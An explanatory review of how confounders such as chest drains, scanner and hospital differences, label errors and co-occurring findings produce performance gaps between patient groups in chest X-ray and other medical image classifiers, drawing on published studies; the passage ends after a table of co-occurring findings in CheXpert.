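# Demographic and comorbidity confounding in medical image classifiers: how race, sex and co-occurring findings produce subgroup performance gaps

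## How image classifiers make errors, and how confounding produces gaps between groups

A medical image classifier is a program that estimates how likely an image, such as a chest X-ray, is to show each of several abnormalities. Developers train these programs on large collections of past images. Proposed uses include moving urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue and giving the radiologist a second opinion.

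Image classifiers make more mistakes in some groups of patients than in others. The groups may differ in sex, race, age or insurance, or in what else the image shows, such as an enlarged heart or a tube in the chest. These characteristics tend to occur together. Older patients tend to have more diseases at once, and staff often X-ray the sickest patients in bed with portable machines, which produce a different kind of image. A gap in error rates between women and men may therefore come from another difference between the women and men who were scanned, which is called confounding. Researchers who agree that a gap exists can still disagree about how much of it confounding explains.

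### From an X-ray to a decision

Most of the research uses chest X-rays, which are the most common imaging examination in the world and which several hospitals have released in bulk. An abnormality that a radiologist or a model reports on an image is a finding. Five findings come up constantly:

- Atelectasis is the partial collapse of lung tissue, which loses its air.
- Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.
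- Pleural effusion is fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall.
- Edema, on a chest X-ray, is fluid in the lung tissue itself, often because the heart is failing.
- Pneumothorax is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors often let out through a tube called a chest drain.

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, built a classifier of a typical kind. They shrank each X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels and passed it through a convolutional neural network, a stack of many layers of small adjustable filters. Out came 14 scores between 0 and 1. Twelve were for abnormalities, one was for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and one was for "no finding". Before training, such scores mean nothing. Training compares them with the correct labels and adjusts the filters, a little at a time, to reduce a penalty called the loss. For one image and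 one finding, with label *y* (1 if the finding is present, 0 if it is absent) and score *p*, the loss is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the finding is present, the loss is about 0.01 for a score of 0.99 and about 4.6 for a score of 0.01, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large network that others have already trained on a great many images. It turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, and the developer trains only a small classifier on those numbers. Shin, Marshall and Komorowski (2025) compared two foundation models this way in *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets*.

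In both designs, the loss depends only on whether the answer matches the label. If most X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a chest drain, a filter that responds to drains can lower the loss as effectively as one that responds to escaped air. A feature such as the drain, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut.

A model calls an image positive when its score is at or above a chosen decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases of disease but also flags more images without it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) considered a hypothetical screening programme and set the threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. At that threshold, their best model also flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia.

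### The public datasets and their labels

Four public collections supply most of the images in this field. The largest, described in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), covers patients who came through the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Irvin and colleagues assembled CheXpert, the Stanford collection. ChestX-ray14 comes from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and grew out of an eight-label version built there, *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017). The Spanish collection, *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019), is labelled in much finer detail than the others.

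| Dataset | Source | Years | Images | Patients | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | 14 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | 14 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 14 |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | about 67,000 | 174 findings |

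Other groups later relabelled MIMIC-CXR with 26 categories and then 40, as *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) recounts.

Labelling this many X-rays by hand would take radiologists years, so the dataset builders used software to extract labels from the reports radiologists had already written. For PadChest, physicians labelled 27% of the reports, and a neural network trained on their work labelled the rest. The CheXpert tool first searches the report's summary for phrases from a list that radiologists drew up. It then applies grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, so "no pleural effusion" counts as negative. Finally, it combines the mentions of each finding into a label, which is positive if any mention is positive, and uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain. In an example from Irvin and colleagues,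 the radiologist reported a diffuse pattern that could be an unusual infection or old scarring, and no consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air). The tool marked lung opacity as present, pneumonia as uncertain and consolidation as absent.

Radiology reports often don't mention findings that are absent. In MIMIC-CXR, radiologists reported atelectasis in 45,088 examinations and explicitly ruled it out in only 937. Anyone who needs negative examples of atelectasis has to count reports that don't mention it as negative.

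The labeling software also misreads reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check the labels of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. One agreed with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59%; for CheXpert, they agreed with 49% and 50%. Neither agreed with more than 40% of the pneumothorax labels in either dataset. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between readers, and 20 images per label is too few to estimate a whole dataset's error rate reliably. But of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist disagreed with the label, the original report supported the objection in 64, so the error was usually in the label rather than the report.

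The "no finding" label is also unreliable. Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist hand-label 687 reports from a sample chosen to cover many abnormalities. The radiologist agreed with only 38% of the software's "no finding" labels. Agreement would be higher in an ordinary mix of patients, where more reports are normal. Researchers use these labels to test models as well as to train them. If the software misreads one group's reports more often than another's, a model will appear to perform worse in that group even when it handles the images equally well.

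### Measuring errors, and a group whose scores run high

Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the model classifies as positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the finding that it classifies as positive, and specificity is 1 minus the FPR. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the FPR. The AUROC (AUC in many papers) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Prevalence is the share of a group's images or patients that have the finding. In CheXpert's training set, it was 40% for pleural effusion and 9% for pneumothorax.

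A hypothetical model shows how these measures are related. Suppose its scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for images without the finding and on 2 for images with it, and the threshold is 1.16. (These scores are on a stretched scale instead of running from 0 to 1, which does not affect their order.) The threshold is 0.84 below the centre of the upper curve, so 80% of that curve lies above it and sensitivity is 0.80. It is 1.16 above the centre of the lower curve, so 12% of that curve lies above it and the FPR is 0.12. The AUROC is the probability that a random score from the upper curve is higher than a random score from the lower one. The difference between two such scores follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, which is positive 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92.

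Suppose every score is 0.3 higher in a second group of patients, perhaps because a different machine took their X-rays. With the same threshold, sensitivity in this group is 0.87 and the FPR is 0.19. The AUROC is still 0.92, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. A study that reported only AUROCs would therefore show no difference between the groups, even though a person without the finding is more than 1.5 times as likely to get a false alarm in the second group. A study that reported only sensitivity would make the model look better for the second group. Raising that group's threshold to 1.46 would give both groups the same sensitivity and FPR without retraining. A 2026 test of 133 models examined how much of a problem a shared threshold is in practice.

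The share of alarms that are correct also depends on prevalence, which is not part of any of these calculations. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.12, about four in five alarms are correct when 40% of patients have the finding, but only about one in sixteen when 1% have it.

In practice, thresholds set at one hospital transfer poorly to another. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network on MIMIC-CXR, fixed its thresholds there and then ran it on CheXpert. Averaged over six labels, sensitivity rose from 0.74 to 0.91 while specificity fell from 0.86 to 0.39, consistent with an upward shift in scores. The AUROC also fell, from 0.89 to 0.51, so the network's ranking of cases had failed as well as its thresholds.

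### When the gap comes from something else

In the same work, Rafferty and Rajan compared another network's results for women and men on the three datasets that record sex. The AUROC was higher for men in all three: 0.85 against 0.80 in CheXpert, 0.93 against 0.90 in ChestX-ray14 and 0.96 against 0.91 in PadChest. They link such gaps to under-representation. Men make up about two thirds of their CheXpert images, but the gap also appears in PadChest, where women are the majority. Something other than the number of women in the training data must therefore contribute, and a confounder is an obvious candidate.

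*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech et al., 2019) describes a confounding variable as one associated with both an explanatory variable and an outcome. In a comparison between groups, the explanatory variable is group membership, and the outcome is the disease or the model's error.

In a second invented example, a model detects 90% of pneumothoraces in patients who have a chest drain and 60% in patients who do not. Both rates are the same for women and men. The only difference between the sexes is that 50% of male cases have a drain, compared with 30% of female cases.

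| | Cases with a drain | Detected, with drain | Detected, no drain | Detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Women | 30% | 90% | 60% | 69% |

Overall sensitivity is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% for men and 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69% for women. Sensitivity differs by six percentage points even though sex has no effect on what the model does with an image. There is no gap among cases with drains or among cases without them, and if 40% of the cases in both sexes had drains, sensitivity would be 72% in both.

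Even though confounding explains the gap, it still affects patients, since the model misses 31 of every 100 women with a pneumothorax and 25 of every 100 men. But the explanation changes the remedy. Adding more X-rays of women to the training data would do little if the new images had the same mix of drained and undrained cases. Better detection of undrained pneumothorax would help both sexes, and women more. If the model detected 80% of undrained cases, sensitivity would rise to 85% for men and 83% for women.

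Cases without a drain also matter more to the clinician, because a patient with a drain usually has a diagnosis already. Zech and colleagues warned that a model trained on NIH images, where drains often accompany pneumothorax, might miss the condition in emergency patients who do not yet have a drain. The opposite mistake also happens. *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (Gadepally, Gomella and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that mistook the tips of drainage catheters for pneumothoraces.

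Confounding can also hide a gap. Suppose the model detects 90% of drained and 60% of undrained cases in men, but only 85% and 55% in women, and that this time 50% of cases in women are drained, against 30% in men. Overall sensitivity is then 69% for men and 70% for women. These figures look fair, although the model does worse for women in both kinds of case.

The way an X-ray is taken can act as a confounder in the same way. Bustos and colleagues explain that the heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front of the body (an AP view) than from the back (a PA view), because the heart is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Staff use AP views for patients who cannot stand. A model trained on too few AP images may report cardiomegaly in a normal heart, and any group with more bedridden patients will have more of these false positives.

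### The hip fracture study

Comparing similar patients works only for characteristics that someone has recorded and thought to check. Badgeley and colleagues showed how much this matters in a 2019 study of 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. About 3% of the images had a reported fracture. The researchers also had data on each patient's age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. A longer list of "hospital process" variables described how the hospital had handled the scan, such as the scanner model, the department and whether the order was a priority.

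They used a network pretrained on everyday photographs, condensed its output for each X-ray to ten numbers and fitted simple statistical models to those numbers. From the image alone, these models identified which type of scanner was used with an AUROC of 1.00. They identified priority orders with an AUROC of 0.79, about as well as they detected fractures (0.78). Hospital process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction. Staff presumably handle patients differently when they already suspect a broken hip, and those differences affect the image.

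The fracture model's 0.78 might come from detecting fractures, or from detecting signs of the kind of patient and visit that tend to go with fractures. To find out which, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture images in the test set but changed the comparison images, looking for a fracture-free image similar to each one on a chosen set of variables. Closer matches made those variables less useful to the model.

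| Fracture-free images in the test | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46–0.58) |

When all the variables were matched, the model did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that it had been predicting fractures indirectly, through the associated variables. Matching on age and sex alone barely changed the result, so a study that balanced only those two would have found no problem with the model. Many public datasets include little else to match on.

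The set-up made failure more likely. The training set held only 572 fracture images, the network received them at 299 by 299 pixels, and condensing each image to ten numbers discarded more detail. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test, matching on fewer variables, on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. Its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching. The Adelaide group had trained on about twice as many images, 12% of them with fractures, and had cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. Some models for a task can therefore rely on confounders while others do not, and the overall AUROC is not enough to tell which do.

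### Models that recognise the hospital

A year earlier, several of the same researchers had found the problem at the level of hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia models on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested them externally on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% in the NIH images. The model trained on both sets reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two sites combined, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

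Much of the 0.931 AUROC reflected which hospital an image came from rather than the state of the lungs. The same model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images from the two sites, while the NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the X-rays, therefore gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the test images from each site. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the field of view to mark left or right, but most other regions of the image also helped identify the hospital.

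To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When prevalence was 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 on Indiana. Training a model for a single hospital would not necessarily solve this. A network could also distinguish, without error, portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

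These networks are several generations old, but the hospital is still easy to identify from the image. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of the four public datasets an image came from. Using only PA views, it reached an average sensitivity of 98.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. *Mask of Truth* (2025) hid parts of medical images from networks and found strong evidence that they could use irrelevant regions of chest X-rays. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) mentions a network that predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans.

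A shortcut in a foundation model's shared network can pass to every classifier built on it (*SHORTKIT-ML*, 2026). Foundation models also remain sensitive to other disease on the image, despite their large-scale training. Raythatha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested how well foundation models detected bowel injury on abdominal CT scans of injured patients. Among patients whose bowel was intact, specificity was 50 to 51 percentage points lower when other organs, such as the liver or spleen, were injured. For models trained specifically for the task, the drop was 12 to 41 points. The prevalence of bowel injury cannot explain these drops, because none of the patients compared had one.

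## Pneumothorax: chest drains and the gap between women and men

An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so a detector is most useful before anyone inserts a chest drain. But hospitals X-ray patients again afterwards to check the drain and the lung, so the public datasets include many images taken after insertion, and the radiologists' reports on them still mention the pneumothorax. In these images the drain is often easier to see than a thin rim of air, so a classifier can use it as a shortcut.

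### Chest drains as a shortcut

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a public reproduction of CheXNet, a classifier trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUROC of 0.87 hid this difference. The model's positive predictions were also correct more often when there was a drain (90% against 60%), although some of that difference probably reflects a higher prevalence of pneumothorax among patients with drains.

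Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the general problem hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" or "fracture" covers several kinds of image. If nobody has labelled the kinds separately, a high average can hide a model's poor performance on a smaller one. The Adelaide hip fracture model, which still performed well after Badgeley and colleagues matched its comparison images, had a milder form of the same weakness. It detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total.

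The drain result held on more than one dataset and did not depend on one radiologist's labels. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022), two data science students labelled CheXpert images until they had 300 pneumothoraces with a drain. The researchers trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on sets of 600 images, half of them with a pneumothorax. No image without a pneumothorax showed a drain, and only the share of pneumothorax cases with a drain varied. On CheXpert, the AUROC was 0.85 when every case had a drain and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images, the same networks scored 0.81 and 0.66. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images improved results with and without drains, but narrowed the gap only from 10 points to 8 on CheXpert and from 17 to 16 on the NIH images.

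A harder test compares patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, so a model that relies on the drain gets the wrong answer. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) ran this test on CheXNet with X-rays of patients lying on their backs in a Munich hospital (1,476 with a pneumothorax and 4,782 without). CheXNet's AUROC was close to chance, between 0.48 and 0.59 depending on the size of the pneumothorax. Even for pneumothoraces more than 2 cm wide, it was only 0.55. In the reverse comparison, where relying on the drain gives the right answer, the AUROC reached 0.875.

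The same researchers also tested CheXNet on 563 upright X-rays from the emergency unit, none of which showed a tube. Zech and colleagues had worried about these patients. CheXNet's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.72, compared with 0.96 for trainee radiologists and 0.84 for trainees in other specialties. Besides missed cases, drains cause false alarms. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists chest tubes among the common sources of false positives in pneumothorax software.

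### A commercial model that passed

A classifier can avoid this failure. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product that reports 124 findings, on 2,557 examinations from Australian clinics and MIMIC-CXR. Three chest radiologists labelled each examination, with access to the patient's other scans and reports. The researchers then removed the patients whose images contained a possible shortcut and recalculated the AUROC.

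| Examinations included | Simple pneumothoraces | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 |
| No chest drain | 65 | 0.986 |
| No fracture or rib removal | 130 | 0.979 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 |
| Patient not upright | 64 | 0.968 |

No subgroup scored below the full set by more than 0.05, the margin Seah and colleagues had chosen as clinically important. For tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe sideways, all results were between 0.995 and 0.998.

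The vendor, Annalise.ai, funded the work, and nine of the eleven authors, though not Oakden-Rayner, were its employees or on secondment to it. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so this was not an external test. The design also left out the comparison that CheXNet failed in Munich. Removing every patient with a drain also removes the drained patients without a pneumothorax, who made up at most 7% of the full set, too few to lower the AUROC on that set much. The results are good evidence that the product can find an undrained pneumothorax, but they provide less evidence about false alarms in patients with drains.

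Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels. The 124 labelled findings included drains, fractures and air under the skin, but not body position, which produced the largest drop. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, which could explain the drop just as well. A network can also still use drains to predict pneumothorax when drains have their own label. The product may have done well simply because its developers had better labels and more examples of undrained cases.

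### Foundation models and unreliable drain labels

The shortcut persists in foundation models. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to match X-rays with the text of radiology reports. These models can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a phrase for the disease and a phrase for "no findings". Five of the six did better when the pneumothorax cases had drains, gaining 0.09 to 0.30 on a score that summarises how often alarms are correct and adjusts for prevalence. The sixth was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax.

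One of those models, MedCLIP, appeared to have a much smaller problem in a later study, but the measure used there gives only weak reassurance. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on MedCLIP's output and measured an AUROC of 0.84 for NIH patients with drains and 0.81 for those without. Each AUROC compares patients only within their own group, so a model that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap.

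Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately made the shortcut strong. In their training images, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of patients without a pneumothorax. They then tested separately on cases where the drain agreed with the diagnosis (both present or both absent) and cases where it did not. A conventional network trained on CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.995 when the two agreed and 0.23 when they did not. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the network tended to rank patients without a pneumothorax above patients with one, as it would if it ranked images mostly by their drains. Classifiers built on two foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, scored about 0.9 when the drain agreed with the diagnosis, and 0.57 and 0.64 respectively when it did not.

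Their remedy starts from the observation that a network's scores absorb the prevalence in each group. Suppose that 75% of drained and 25% of undrained training images show a pneumothorax. An image with no other evidence either way will then score about 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. If *π* is the prevalence in an image's drain group and *π\** is a prevalence chosen for both groups, a score *r* can be converted to

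*r′* = (*π\**/*π*) *r* / [(*π\**/*π*) *r* + ((1 − *π\**)/(1 − *π*)) (1 − *r*)]

With *π\** set to 0.5, both of those uninformative scores become 0.5. An undrained image that scored 0.40, presumably because some escaped air was visible, rises to 0.67. A drained image that scored 0.70 falls to 0.44, so the undrained image now ranks higher. Kina and Petersen fitted a more flexible version of this correction to validation images. It brought the conventional network to 0.73 on both kinds of case without retraining, which means the network had kept some information about the lung itself. However, the test split held only 100 images, and using the correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

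That information is often missing. The NIH dataset has no drain labels. Many researchers use NEATX, a set of manual labels, but it covers only the NIH images with a pneumothorax. To label the rest, researchers train a drain detector on NEATX. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in held-out NEATX images and was 97.1% accurate. But that test gives little evidence of how well the detector works on images without a pneumothorax, which are the ones researchers need it to label.

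Some evidence suggests that such labels are poor. Pedersen and colleagues took theirs from a detector that Sourget and colleagues had trained. In three of five images they examined closely, the detector had missed a drain, though five hand-picked images are too few to estimate an error rate. The detector may also flag too many drains, since the labels mark 46% of the NIH test images without a pneumothorax as drained, compared with 13% in Munich. Alternatively, the NIH may have treated more patients with drains.

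### Women's share of the training images

Models also differ in how well they detect pneumothorax in women and in men. Researchers have proposed three explanations: too few women in the training data, breast tissue, and devices such as drains.

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of training data directly by building training sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. They kept the total number of images constant and gave women and men the same number of images of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and confirmed the pattern with three network designs on both the NIH and CheXpert data.

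Networks trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. When only 25% of the training images came from the patient's own sex, the average AUROC across the 14 diseases was significantly lower than at 50%. Raising the share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. A balanced training set therefore worked about as well for each sex as one made up entirely of that sex.

Because only the sex ratio changed, this is strong evidence that a severe shortage of one sex harms performance for that sex. It explains much less about models trained on the usual datasets, because women supplied 43.5% of the NIH images and about 40% of the CheXpert images, much closer to balance than the 25% at which Larrazabal and colleagues showed harm. A shortage of women also cannot explain why some diseases were easier to detect in women. A later group pointed out that, in the same results, some diseases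 were easier to detect in women and others in men even when the training set was half female.

### Breast tissue

Breast tissue absorbs X-rays, so the lung behind it receives less exposure. This is a known difficulty for radiologists. According to the review *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), the resulting shadow can hide an abnormality or be mistaken for one, especially at the base of the lungs.

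Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether the shadow also explains the gap in classifiers. Some NIH patients have a single X-ray and others have as many as 184, so a few very sick people can dominate both training and testing. To prevent this, Weng and colleagues kept one image per patient, choosing one with the disease where possible. They then trained separate networks for each disease on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female.

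For pneumothorax, the networks did better on men in the NIH data and better on women in CheXpert, whatever the mix of men and women in the training images. In the NIH data, this held even when every training image was of a woman. Shadows from breast tissue could explain the NIH result, but if they made pneumothorax harder to detect, the networks should have done worse on women in CheXpert too.

Weng and colleagues also cropped the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. In another experiment, they tested CheXpert-trained pneumothorax networks on NIH images and NIH-trained networks on CheXpert images. A large gap appeared only on the NIH images, regardless of which dataset the network was trained on, so the cause must lie largely in those images or their labels.

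These results make breast tissue an unlikely main cause of the pneumothorax gap, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. Cropping removes the lower lungs along with the breasts, and in CheXpert a larger disadvantage for men could hide a real one for women. The evidence is more limited for other diseases, since Weng and colleagues ran the exchange between datasets only for pneumothorax. They suggested label errors, image quality and unmeasured confounders as possible causes, but did not identify a cause.

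### Slice discovery

Unmeasured confounders are difficult to find because nobody has labelled them. Slice discovery searches for them by looking for slices, or sets of images that share some characteristic, on which a model does unusually badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had used an early version on the NIH pneumothorax images, grouping them by the features the network had computed, without using any information about drains. Drains were present in 17% of images in the group with many errors, compared with 84% in the group with few. The same approach failed to separate the important subsets in a collection of limb X-rays. Other researchers have used clustering to audit a cardiomegaly model.

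Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, developed a more elaborate version and applied it to the gap between women and men. It has four steps:

1. Run each image through the classifier and record the numbers in its second-to-last layer, which are what the classifier bases its answer on.
2. Add a small layer that condenses these to 128 numbers, and train it on the same diagnosis so that it keeps the information relevant to the answer.
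3. Group images with similar numbers into clusters, handling images with and without the disease separately. The algorithm models each cluster as a multidimensional bell curve, and a statistical criterion sets the number of clusters.
4. Rank the clusters by their Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the model's score and *y* is the label.

A pneumothorax with a score of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01, and one with a score of 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.64, so a high average marks a cluster on which the classifier performs poorly. AUROC can't be calculated within a cluster, because each cluster contains only images with the disease or only images without it. The algorithm does not identify what the images in a poorly performing cluster have in common, so someone has to look at them, or compare them with any available labels, and then test the resulting hypothesis.

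Chest drains were the proposed explanation for the gap between women and men in pneumothorax classification. In both datasets and for both sexes, the networks gave higher scores to images with a drain, whether or not there was a pneumothorax. They did worst on images showing a pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without a pneumothorax. Women and men also had drains at different rates.

| Share of images with a drain | Men | Women |
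|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures could explain why the gap changes direction. In the NIH data, more of the men's pneumothoraces have a drain, which helps the networks detect them and raises measured performance on men. In CheXpert, the difference is among patients without a pneumothorax. Drains are more common in the men in this group, so the networks produce more false positives for men and their measured performance on men falls.

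Olesen and colleagues tested this on CheXpert. When drains were left at their natural frequency in the test images, the AUROC differed significantly between women and men (p < 0.001). When they chose test images so that women and men had drains equally often, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This is the most direct evidence for any of the three explanations, because changing the suspected cause changed the gap.

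This is still one experiment on one finding in one dataset. CheXpert had drain labels for only 972 images, and a non-significant difference in such a small sample may still be real. Weng and colleagues saw the larger gap in the NIH data, where Olesen and colleagues could not run the full test because the images without a pneumothorax had no drain labels. The difference between men and women in the share of cases drained, shown in the NIH row of the table, looks too small to explain a large gap. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues measured AUROCs about 0.16 apart for drained and undrained cases on NIH images, so if 6.7% more of the men's cases are drained, the men's AUROC rises by only about 0.01. Drains among the unlabelled patients might contribute more.

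The drain labels may also be unreliable. A little under half of the NIH pneumothoraces were labeled as having a drain, whereas Oakden-Rayner found drains in 80% of those in the NIH test set. The samples were different, but Olesen and colleagues treated the discrepancy as a reason for caution.

For atelectasis, Olesen and colleagues noticed a different device in the images when they looked at the best and worst clusters: the wires of heart monitors (ECG wires). They labelled 100 images from each cluster to check.

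| Share of images with ECG wires | Best cluster | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The networks did well on atelectasis when wires were present and badly on healthy lungs when wires were present, as expected if they used the wires as a shortcut. However, monitored patients are often sicker and lying down, so the networks may have been responding to something else associated with the wires. Olesen and colleagues suggested that wires explain the atelectasis gap between women and men, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not report how often wires appeared in each sex or test the networks with wires balanced between the sexes.

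### What remains of the gap

Some difference between the sexes may remain even when drains are held constant. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues fixed who had a drain in their tests, and AUROCs were still generally higher for women, but with 600 images per test this could be chance. Co-occurring findings may also contribute to the gap. The best and worst clusters in the pneumothorax study by Olesen and colleagues also differed in patients' other diseases, but they did not test whether this contributed.

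Slice discovery could also miss the cause altogether, especially when the cause is harder to see than a chest drain. Training encourages a network to discard details that do not help with the diagnosis, such as small differences in how a machine produced the image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering the network's own features may then fail to reveal a problem with those details.

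Recent models often show little difference in AUROC between women and men. Pedersen and colleagues found no notable difference for pneumothorax on the NIH test images, although Weng and colleagues had found a large one on the same dataset. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports a difference of 0.001 to 0.003 on the same test set, averaged over all its findings, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found significant AUROC differences between the sexes in only one of five chest X-ray datasets. Rafferty and Rajan, however, found gaps between the sexes even though they used only PA views, which excludes most bedridden patients.

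## Several findings on one X-ray: where research models and commercial tools go wrong

Other findings, like chest drains, can accompany a disease on an X-ray. A patient with heart failure often has an enlarged heart, edema and pleural effusions at the same time. If such findings cause errors, they can create gaps between groups, as drains do, because some groups, such as older people, tend to have more of them.

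### How a second finding causes an error

One finding can hide another. Pleural fluid appears white and covers the lung behind it, so a tumour or collapsed area there may not be visible, and the classifier misses it.

Findings can also look alike. Atelectasis and consolidation both appear as opacities, which are white areas in lung that should look dark. Lung without air absorbs more of the beam, whether the air has escaped or fluid has replaced it. A classifier may correctly detect the opacity but mislabel it.

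Correlations in the training data can cause errors too. *C2A* (Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) counted how often five findings appeared together in CheXpert's training images.

| Images with | Also cardiomegaly | Also edema | Also consolidation | Also atelectasis | Also pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | – | 49% | 18% | 30% | 48% |
| Edema | 26% | – | 17% | 30% | 51% |
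| Consolidation | 15% | 26% | – | 64% | 54% |
| Atelectasis | 16% | 29% | 41% | – | 54% |
| Pleural effusion | 17% | 34% | 23% | 37% | – |

They counted uncertain labels as positive. When a radiologist wrote that an opacity could be atelectasis or consolidation, the case counted as positive for both, so the 64% probably overstates how many patients with consolidation also had atelectasis.

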